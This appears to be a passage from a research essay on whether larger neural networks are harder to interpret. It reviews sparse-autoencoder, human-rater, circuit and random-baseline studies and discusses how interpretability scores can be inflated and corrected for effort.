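### How much of the gap comes from width?

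The gap between the two Qwen3 models is 0.053. We can estimate how much it would shrink if the 8B model's dictionary had twice as many latents and twice as many active at once, which would match the other model's dictionary relative to width.

On Llama-3.1 8B, which is as wide as Qwen3-8B, doubling the latents from 32,000 to 64,000 at the same number of training tokens raised explained variance by 0.022, about two-fifths of the gap. Quadrupling the latents raised it by only 0.039, so the number of latents alone probably does not explain the result.

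The number of active latents seems to matter more. Koriagin and colleagues' JumpReLU dictionary for Llama had about 100 active latents instead of 32 and scored 0.083 higher. Interpolating to 64 gives a gain of 0.04 to 0.05, though some of that may come from the different type of dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measures 44 publicly released dictionaries, reports an error of 0.186 for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 76 active latents, compared with 0.226 for one with 38.

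| Basis for the estimate | Gain from doubling latents | Gain from doubling active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.022 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Fitted formula for GPT-4 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Gemma 2 2B | not available | 0.039 |

Doubling both would raise explained variance by 0.073 under the GPT-4 formula, and the Llama figures add up to a similar gain of 0.06 to 0.07. The 8B model would then score about 0.80 to 0.82, the same as the 1.7B model or slightly higher.

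This is a rough prediction based on other models. The original gap is also uncertain because each dictionary was trained only once. Koriagin and colleagues found that explained variance on Llama differed by 0.032 between layers 5 and 15, and by 0.048 between Python code and mathematical text. A slightly unlucky choice of layer could account for much of the difference between the Qwen3 models.

Researchers could test the prediction with *Qwen-Scope*'s existing dictionaries for the two models, which have either 50 or 100 active latents. Comparing the 1.7B model at 50 with the 8B model at 100 would match both the expansion factor and the ratio of active latents to model width, which is 2.4% in each case.

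Such a test would still need to account for unusually large activations, because a dictionary can score well on explained variance by reproducing a few of them and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a "content" error that leaves out their contribution. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, the total error was 0.226 and the content error was 0.238. That difference is small, but if it is larger in one model than in another, the two models' scores are not comparable.

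Matching active latents to the width also means that an analyst would have to read 64 latents per token for the 8B model, compared with 32 for the 1.7B model. For someone who can read only 32 per token, the larger model is less well explained, whatever the reason.

### A fixed task for human raters

Zimmermann and colleagues kept human effort the same across their nine vision models. When raters saw natural images as explanations, they answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model. With synthetic images, their scores were lower and tended to be worse for models that classified images more accurately.

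The study matched the strength of the explanations across units but let the compute vary. The researchers tuned the synthetic images separately for each unit until the images activated it at least as strongly as any natural image did. Making one batch took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card, depending mostly on the width of the layer.

The experiment could also have missed small effects of model size. The researchers designed it to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. In their pilot, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, we calculate a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two models. The result rules out a large benefit from scale, but a larger model could still be a few points easier or harder to interpret.

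The questions were also easy, because raters had to distinguish images at opposite extremes of a unit's activity. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic explanations fell close to chance. High scores on the easy version show only that people can recognise what activates a unit most, so two models could score the same and still differ in how well people understand their units' typical behaviour.

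Another problem with this kind of task is that raters can sometimes choose the right image by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which provide almost no information about it. Raters should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

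In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. But if we instead divide each gain by the largest gain possible above the baseline, the two models practically tie, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control covered only two of the nine models, so we don't know whether scores would still be flat across model sizes if all nine were corrected.

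### Clicking on a feature instead

Colin and colleagues designed a new experiment without this shortcut. They trained a dictionary for each of six vision transformers, with an expansion factor of 10 and 38 active latents. They used the same 559 photographs for every model and picked the three latents that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Some latents were picked for several photographs, so the number of different latents ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

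For each latent, participants saw a synthetic image, nine natural images that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in those images it was active. They then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. The researchers scored these clicks for *localizability*, on a scale where 50 corresponds to a spot with average activation. In a separate task, participants described the latent in words. An image-and-text model rated how well each description matched the images (*plausibility*), and a text model rated how similar different people's descriptions were (*agreement*). After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

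| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Explained variance of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 0.73 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 0.90 |
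| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 0.80 |

The study was mainly about training methods, and its only comparison of sizes is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which is twice as wide. People located ViT-B's latents more accurately, by 5.7 points, and agreed slightly more about what they were. Their descriptions were equally plausible for both models. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B was still 4.6 points ahead. The other models are all the same size as ViT-B, and the four trained without labels scored lower than ViT-B on localizability and agreement.

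One pair of models can't establish a trend. Localizability differs by 15 points between models of the same size, so the training method mattered far more here than size did. ViT-S looks easier to understand than the larger DINOv2 model but harder to understand than the larger ViT-B.

The last column shows almost the same explained variance for ViT-S and ViT-B, which had equal expansion factors and equal numbers of active latents. Across all six models, better reconstruction tended to go with *lower* localizability (a rank correlation of −0.77 by our calculation, though six models are too few to be confident). SigLIP had the best reconstruction and nearly the lowest localizability. The gap in explained variance between the Qwen3 models therefore doesn't show whether a person would find the larger model's latents harder to understand.

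### More units or more answers per unit?

A researcher with a fixed budget for human raters can test many units briefly or a few units thoroughly. Colin and colleagues examined this choice in a pilot on 80 neurons of DINOv2. They took the average score from all the data as the reference, repeatedly drew smaller samples, and measured how much the samples' averages varied.

| Design | Standard deviation of the model's score |
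|---|---|
| 10 units, all answers | 0.029 |
| 30 units, all answers | 0.014 |
| 60 units, all answers | 0.006 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 1 answer | 0.038 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 3 answers | 0.028 |
| 80 units, 10 images, 1 answer each | 0.008 |

They conclude that covering more units is the better use of the budget. The table is weak evidence for this because the designs use very different numbers of answers. The design with one image and one answer uses only 80, while the one with 30 units and all their answers uses at least 300. The error for 60 units is also too low, because that sample contains three-quarters of the reference it is compared with. The first three rows are close to what we would expect from drawing units without replacement from a group of 80 whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1. For a model with thousands of units, sampling 60 would give an error of about 0.013,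 more than twice the value in the table.

The conclusion is still correct, and we can derive it directly. Suppose a study tests $m$ randomly chosen units with $r$ answers each, for a total of $B = mr$ answers. The variance of the model's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{unit}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{unit}}$ measures how much units really differ and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ measures how much answers about the same unit vary. With a fixed budget, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as the study covers more units. The most precise estimate of the average therefore comes from asking one question about each of as many units as possible.

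For each model, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 answers on each of 84 units. These 2,520 answers gave a standard error of about 1.6 points. Collecting one answer on each of 2,520 different units would cost the same in payments to raters and give a standard error of about 0.8 points (our calculation, for a model that scores 80%). The margin of error on a difference between two models would fall from about 4.5 points to 2.2, enough to detect some effects the original study could have missed.

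But the study would then need synthetic images for 30 times as many units. At two to 90 minutes per batch, a single batch for each of 2,520 units would take 84 to 3,780 hours on a graphics card. The results would also provide almost no information about any particular unit, so 30 answers per unit are worthwhile for someone who wants to know which units people can interpret.

### Automated scores

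Automated scores may favour larger models, though they are attractive for comparing model sizes because language models can rate far more latents than people can. Gao and colleagues criticise a scoring method from 2023 because it gives high scores to labels that are too broad. In one example, a latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. If a larger model needs a larger dictionary, its scores could be inflated more than a smaller model's.

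Automated scores can also be insensitive to effort. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates dictionaries with 64,000 latents for Qwen3-8B. In one series, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the automated score only from 0.852 to 0.866, while feature absorption rose from 2.6% to 12%. If the score barely changes when the dictionaries for one model change this much, similar scores for a small and a large model are weak evidence that the two models are equally easy to understand.

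### The same circuit with more parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits across the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same way. The study covered four simple tasks, including the one described earlier of choosing the correct name from two, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

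They used the refined version of attribution patching, which took the same number of passes for every model. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with those from a corrupted prompt, so the size of the circuit could vary.

For the task with two names, the researchers first worked out how the circuit operates in the 160-million-parameter model. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers then measured how much of the larger models' performance depended on the same steps. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The circuits differed slightly, and one type of head, for example, was missing from the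 160-million-parameter circuit but present in others.

Work already done on the smaller models gave analysts a head start on the larger ones, so the effort was less equal than it seems. The tests checked for a known mechanism and might have missed an additional one that only the larger models use.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of attention heads and MLP blocks in the circuit was 0.6 for one task, 0.72 for two others and 0.9 for the fourth. With six model sizes, only the 0.9 correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level (our calculation), although all four are positive. Larger models also have more heads in total, so a circuit can have more components and still make up a smaller share of the model.

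Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit analysis because of the compute required. These models would have needed the same number of passes as the smaller ones, but each pass takes more compute in a larger model. The researchers also warn that they chose tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may have several solutions, and larger models might use different ones.

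One study found that the relevant attention heads appeared after a similar number of training tokens in models of different sizes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that in a single small model, Pythia-14M, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in training regardless of the random seed. This makes it less likely that the agreement across sizes was due to chance, but it doesn't show that the result holds for larger models.

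### More parts, about equally clear

| Study | Same for every model | Allowed to vary | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Active latents, target error | Latents, share of width | More latents needed |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Latents, training tokens | Expansion factor, compute | Less variance explained |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Units, raters, task | Machine time, architecture | No clear difference |
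| Colin and colleagues, ViT-S and ViT-B | Trials, expansion factor, active latents | Latents | Slightly easier to locate |
| Tigges and colleagues | Passes, share of performance kept | Circuit size, compute per pass | Similar mechanism, more parts |

The dictionary and circuit studies suggest that a larger model takes more pieces to describe with the same accuracy, while the human studies suggest that a typical piece is no harder to interpret. Both can be true because they concern different meanings of "harder to understand", and together they fit the evidence better than the claim that larger models are simply more or less interpretable.

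The main weakness of this explanation is that the evidence for its two halves comes from different kinds of model. The human studies cover vision models (the largest in Zimmermann and colleagues' study has 89 million parameters), while the dictionary studies cover language models with billions of parameters. None of the five studies measured both the number of pieces and how clear they are to people across several sizes of one language model.

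If the explanation is right, the result depends largely on the definition of equal effort. An analyst who labels 100 randomly chosen latents in each model will find the labels about equally good and see no effect of size. If the analyst instead has to explain 80% of each model's performance on a task, the larger model will take more hours. An analyst who spends the same number of hours on each model will understand each piece about equally well but cover a smaller fraction of the larger one.

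## Can enough effort make any network look interpretable?

To explain a larger share of a large model, an analyst has to search through more latents, candidate labels and possible circuits. A longer search can find real structure, but it can also raise the score without improving understanding. Researchers have obtained high scores even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. Scores can rise without better understanding in several ways, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

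### Keeping the best of many attempts

Suppose an analyst writes $N$ explanations for one latent, scores each on a sample of text and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the explanation's true quality plus noise, because the sample suits some explanations better than others by chance. Picking the highest score therefore favours lucky explanations as well as good ones.

In the simplest case, all $N$ explanations are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score then exceeds that explanation's true quality by $a_N\sigma$ on average, where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 explanations, $a_N$ is about 2.5.

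Take explanations that correctly predict whether a latent is active on 70% of passages. If the analyst tests each one on 100 passages, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or about 0.046. We calculated the rest of this invented example from the formula:

| Explanations tried | $a_N$ | Winner's average score | Winner's average score on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
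| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Scoring the winner again on new passages removes the effect of luck, as the last column shows. The winner's luck came from the first set of passages, so its expected score on new ones is its true quality. This works only if the analyst reports the new score whatever it is. If the analyst rescores the top ten and again keeps the best, the expected score is inflated again, as in the second row of the table.

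Usually some explanations really are better than others. If their true qualities have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = \sigma$, half of the lead remains after rescoring. Trying more explanations is therefore worthwhile, as long as the analyst doesn't report the score used to pick the winner. The inflation is also smaller if every candidate is scored on the same passages, because the candidates' scores then share some of their noise.

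Even a choice between two explanations can depend on noise. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) scored 105 explanations of 49 latents in GPT-2 small, about two per latent. (This is a different Chen from the one who priced labels.) When Chen split the test passages in half, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% of latents with one set of passages and 31% with another.

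An explanation also has to be tested on passages that the language model writing it has not seen. Delphi, an open-source package for automated labelling, uses the same random seed to draw the examples for writing an explanation and the examples for testing it. Chen found that, for every latent, 10 of the 50 test examples had already been shown to the language model that wrote the explanation.

A score inflated by luck tends to fall most on new text for networks with the least interpretable structure to find, as it did for Pythia-70m in the study of individual weights described earlier.

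The more latents a dictionary has, the more likely it is that a useless one will score well by luck. Gao and colleagues searched all the latents for the one that best answered each of their 61 questions. If every latent were useless and independent, the best of 16,384 would score about 4.0 standard deviations of noise above the average, and the best of 16 million about 5.4 (our calculation). Testing the chosen latent on new text removes this kind of luck. It doesn't rule out meaningless latents that really do correlate with the concept, and a dictionary with millions of latents probably contains some.

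### Copying without explaining

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues describe a dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time, which is an even more extreme case than the lookup table described earlier. If its directions fill the space densely, every activation vector has a direction that matches it exactly, so the same directions would work for any network of that width.

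Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Each activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries. If these vectors pointed evenly in all directions, getting the error below 0.1 with one active latent would take more than $10^{383}$ latents (our calculation). Real activations are more concentrated, which is why ordinary dictionaries can work.

But the same problem does appear at realistic sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time on average. They trained four types of dictionary on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9%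 of the true features, almost all of them common.

The fourth type, which Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, recovered 43% of the features. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other three found almost none. The result therefore weakens Gao and colleagues' work less than it weakens most other work. But anyone who compares two models by explained variance alone can't tell whether the dictionaries found the models' features or other components that add up to the same activations.

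### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the task with two names, for instance, the algorithm might store which name the sentence repeats as a variable, then output the other name. To test whether the network does this, they look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which should hold the variable.

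The researchers then run the network on two prompts, translate the activations, and copy the numbers for the variable from one prompt to the other. They translate the result back and let the network finish. If the algorithm is right, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's does after the same copy. The share of cases where this happens is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

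Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They prove that a perfect map always exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
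3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be laid out in order across the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the inputs and supply activations that lead to the required answer. The network contributes little beyond a unique code for each input. Sutter and colleagues defend the assumptions as roughly true in practice, but acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

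The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They trained a reversible neural network to serve as the map for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the learned maps reached 100% accuracy at every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models violate its fifth assumption.

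The test prompts were new, but they used the same names as the training prompts. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the training prompts, accuracy was low. Testing on more prompts with the original names would have missed this problem, because what the maps had learned carried over to new prompts with those names.

On the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify that formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the answer themselves.

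### Control tasks

Researchers had already encountered this problem with *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. A probe may be highly accurate because the activations encode the property, or because it has memorised which words are nouns.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representations or the probe's ability to memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They created a control task by giving each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

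In an invented example, a complex probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simple one scores 93% and 60%. The simple probe is much better evidence about the model because its accuracy is 33 points higher on the real task than on random labels, compared with 5 points for the complex probe.

Researchers can test any kind of interpretation effort by running the same search where there is nothing to find and seeing how well it does. Some controls replace the subject model with a random network, while others keep the subject model and randomise the dictionary or the explanations.

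### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used an expansion factor of 64, 32 active latents and 100 million training tokens. For each dictionary, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model write and test explanations of them.

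They also included a control in which no explanation should work. Each time a token appeared, they gave the trained model fresh random noise instead, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

At every size, the random models scored much closer to the trained models than to this control. The study reports its scores as curves without stating averages, so we can't quantify the remaining gap between random and trained models. Training the dictionaries on ten times as many tokens gave similar results for the two models tested, so undertraining doesn't explain these results.

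A random network can have interpretable latents because text is already full of patterns, and random weights don't destroy them. Such a network still gives the word "trainers" roughly the same activations each time it appears, so a dictionary can learn a latent for it. One untrained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had that latent, while a latent in the trained version responded to phrases about economic development.

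Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If a share $p_t$ of the activity falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is zero when a latent responds to a single token. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that were spread over many tokens and still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that dictionaries find nothing in trained models, only that a high average score doesn't show that they found something learned.

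Later tests suggest that the result depends strongly on the measure. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for dictionaries, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. The trained model scored clearly higher than the random one at predicting known properties of text from a few latents, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. The random model scored higher on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. *SAEBench* warns that its tests were designed to compare dictionaries for the same model. Classifiers trained on a random model are less accurate to begin with, which makes scores from the two models hard to compare.

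In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for CLIP with an untrained dictionary and with random activations. Only two kinds of score clearly separated the trained dictionaries from both baselines, including the study's own method, which matches latents to concepts that people had annotated in the images.

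### How random is a random baseline?

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained subject model and randomised parts of the dictionary. They worked mainly on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, and a *frozen encoder* has random rules for when each latent responds. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start random and can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

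| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | not stated | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | not stated | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row comes from JumpReLU dictionaries and the others from a type called BatchTopK. The number of active latents varies between rows.)

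Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained dictionaries. This is nearly true of the soft-frozen version, but "random" does not describe that version well. By our calculations, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a new direction that training moves it toward, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen dictionary could therefore learn a great deal.

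The strictly frozen versions are the fairer test, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. But the frozen decoder ties with the trained dictionary on prediction from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having tens of thousands of latents is enough to raise that score. A comparison of model sizes would therefore be hard to trust if it used this measure and gave the larger model a larger dictionary.

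### Earning the score from the layout of the test

A score can also be high because the test reveals the answers. In a common test called *fuzzing*, a language model gets an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In October 2026, Chen reported that simple rules that don't use the explanation can pass this test.

Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests for GPT-2 small. Its passages are 17 tokens long and cut around the point where the latent is most active, so in 91.3% of the positive examples that point is the middle token. The rule "say yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979 on 500 random latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that took the test. (Guessing scores 0.5.)

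Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the negative examples are placed at random, the rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically clear. A second rule, which scored 0.969, only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions.

Chen also derives a limit for rules of this kind. If $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much the marks on positive and negative examples differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, then no rule that reads only the marks can score above

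$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

Drawing both sets of marks from the same distribution would therefore make every such rule no better than guessing, though Chen has not built a test this way.

In OpenAI's older 2023 test, a model predicts a neuron's activity token by token. The test's files list the five passages with the most activity first. Predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true values, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it couldn't have used this cue, but the comparison shows how low the published score is.

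Chen found no proof that the cues changed any conclusions. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, to score 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on natural text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the natural text, but the order of the latents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. With shuffled explanations, the score on the natural text was only 0.013, so Jev was using the explanations.

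A scorer trained on such data is more worrying, because it can reach most of its score without explanations. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% as high.

These cues probably don't account for the random-network result, even though Heap and colleagues also used fuzzing, with software from the same family as Delphi. If their language model had relied on the marks and ignored the explanations, it should also have scored well on the noise control, and it did not.

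### Larger models get larger searches

Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet usually receive the largest searches, with good reason, but a larger search also inflates scores more. In the invented example above, suppose the true quality is 0.70 for both a small and a large model. An analyst who tries 10 explanations per latent for the small model and 1,000 for the large one would report 0.77 and 0.85, making the large model look easier to understand.

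Using the same method for both models doesn't fully solve this, because some methods have more adjustable parameters when applied to larger models. A linear alignment map like the one Sutter and colleagues used has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable parameters for activations of width $d$. That is 2.7 million for Gemma 2 2B and 6.4 million for Gemma 2 9B (our calculation), so the larger model gets a more flexible map even though both maps are linear.

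Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores rose with model size in both trained and random models. They suspect that the dictionaries are responsible, since a fixed expansion factor gives a wider model more latents, each of which can be more specific. Whatever the cause, a rise that also appears in networks that have learned nothing is not evidence that larger models learn clearer concepts. Comparing sizes therefore requires an untrained control at each size, searched with the same effort as the trained model.

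### Do interventions rule out false explanations?

Many interpretability researchers would reply that descriptions of activity are only the first step. An explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the network, and a lucky description will usually fail that test. If a false explanation has a probability $p$ of passing one intervention test, and the tests are independent, the expected number of false explanations out of $N$ that pass $m$ tests is

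$$N p^m$$

If 100 false explanations each have probability $p = 0.1$ of passing a test, on average ten pass one test, but only 0.1 pass three independent tests. A few good experiments can therefore offset the effect of a very large search.

However, interventions can become part of the search. Sutter and colleagues got perfect intervention scores on random networks because they trained their maps to make the interventions succeed. The causal editing test in Korznikov and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem. It checks whether swapping latents can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French. But the test first trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so a dictionary with more latents offers more combinations to choose from.

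Even so, interventions exposed some of the false explanations. The strictly frozen dictionaries scored about 0.1 lower than the trained one on causal editing, and the alignment maps failed on new names. We think the reply holds for interventions that played no part in choosing the explanation and that differ from those that did. It is much weaker when a method is tuned on interventions and then tested on more of the same kind.

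## How can results be corrected for the cost of interpretation?

Tests on new text and independent interventions rule out many false explanations. Even so, valid scores for two models can take very different amounts of effort to obtain. Researchers can correct for this difference in at least six ways. These corrections don't always favour the same model, so a claim about model size can depend on which correction the researcher chose.

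### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose that a small and a large model have these effort curves, which we invented:

$$S_{\text{small}}(E) = 0.80 - 0.30\,E^{-0.3} \qquad S_{\text{large}}(E) = 0.85 - 0.60\,E^{-0.3}$$

Effort $E$ starts at one unit. The first number in each formula is the ceiling, and the second is how far below the ceiling the score starts. With one unit of effort, the small model scores 0.50 and the large one 0.25. Their scores are equal at about 392 units, where both are 0.75. Suppose also that the large model used 100 times as much pretraining compute, for instance because it has ten times the parameters and was trained on ten times the tokens.

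| Correction | What it compares | Small | Large | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | Scores at 100 units each | 0.725 | 0.699 | Small |
| Equal share of pretraining compute | Scores at 10 and 1,000 units | 0.650 | 0.774 | Large |
| Cost of a fixed score | Units needed to reach 0.70 | 39 | 102 | Small |
| Ceiling | Scores with unlimited effort | 0.80 | 0.85 | Large |
| Untrained control | Lead over an untrained network at 10,000 units each | 0.331 | 0.312 | Small |
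| Whole curve | Scores at every budget | Ahead below 392 units | Ahead above 392 units | Depends on budget |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two models' curves cross. If the small model's curve were above the large one's at every budget, the small model would score higher at any equal budget, reach any given score with a smaller budget, and have a maximum score at least as high. A comparison at equal shares could still favour the large model, because that model would receive more effort.

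### Equal budgets and equal shares

An equal budget suits a team with fixed resources. The large model's lead is then

$$S_{\text{large}}(E) - S_{\text{small}}(E) = 0.05 - 0.30\,E^{-0.3}$$

It trails by 0.10 at 10 units and by 0.025 at 100 units but leads by 0.012 at 1,000 units, so each result applies only to the budget tested.

Which method performs better also depends on the unit used to measure the budget. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019; cited in other papers as Dodge et al.) compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences. Simple logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials of randomly chosen settings, and a neural network did with more. One trial of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while one trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. In the time the network takes to run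 10 trials, logistic regression could run 250 (our calculation), so measuring the budget in seconds would change the point at which the network overtakes logistic regression.

The same thing happens with labels. The filter that Jedryszek and Crook tested on Boltz-1 reduced cost by a larger percentage than it reduced the number of evaluations, because the judging model wrote shorter answers for the latents the filter kept. Those answers averaged 351 output tokens per trial, compared with 473 for the rest. If a large model has more ambiguous latents than a small one, an equal number of evaluations will cost more for the large model.

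An equal share of pretraining compute suits a team whose budget grows with the models. Write $P$ for a model's pretraining compute and $\phi$ for the share. The large model's lead is then

$$S_{\text{large}}(\phi P_{\text{large}}) - S_{\text{small}}(\phi P_{\text{small}})$$

With our two curves, the large model leads at every budget once its pretraining compute is more than about 10 times the small model's. The large model starts twice as far below its ceiling as the small model does, but ten times the effort roughly halves that gap, which offsets the difference.

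This correction can change which model scores higher for reasons unrelated to model size. Suppose a share allows the small model 1 unit and the large model 100, and they score 0.50 and 0.70. If the developer trains the small model on 100 times as many tokens, its allowance also rises to 100 units. Its score then rises to 0.72, above the large model's, even if its effort curve hasn't changed. Applying an equal share to analysts is also unrealistic, because a developer with five analysts for the small model would need 500 for the large one.

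Some comparisons with unequal budgets are still usable. Card and colleagues point out that if the model with the smaller budget scores higher, giving it a larger budget would not change the result. If the model with the larger budget scores higher, the cause might be the model, the budget or both. This reasoning assumes that the score never falls as the budget grows, which isn't true of every measure.

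We can apply this correction to the Qwen3 results described earlier. The dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues trained for the 8B model took twice as much compute as the one for the 1.7B model but explained less variance. If both had been trained with the larger amount of compute, the 1.7B model's dictionary should still have explained more variance, because extra compute shouldn't make it worse. We can't tell which would have explained more if each had received the same share of its model's pretraining compute, because the 8B model's dictionary received a smaller share.

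### The cost of a fixed score

An auditor may need explanations of a certain quality and want to know what they will cost. For a model with ceiling $c$ and starting gap $b$, the effort needed to reach a score $s$ is

$$E(s) = \left(\frac{b}{c-s}\right)^{1/0.3}$$

| Target score | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.70 | 39 | 102 |
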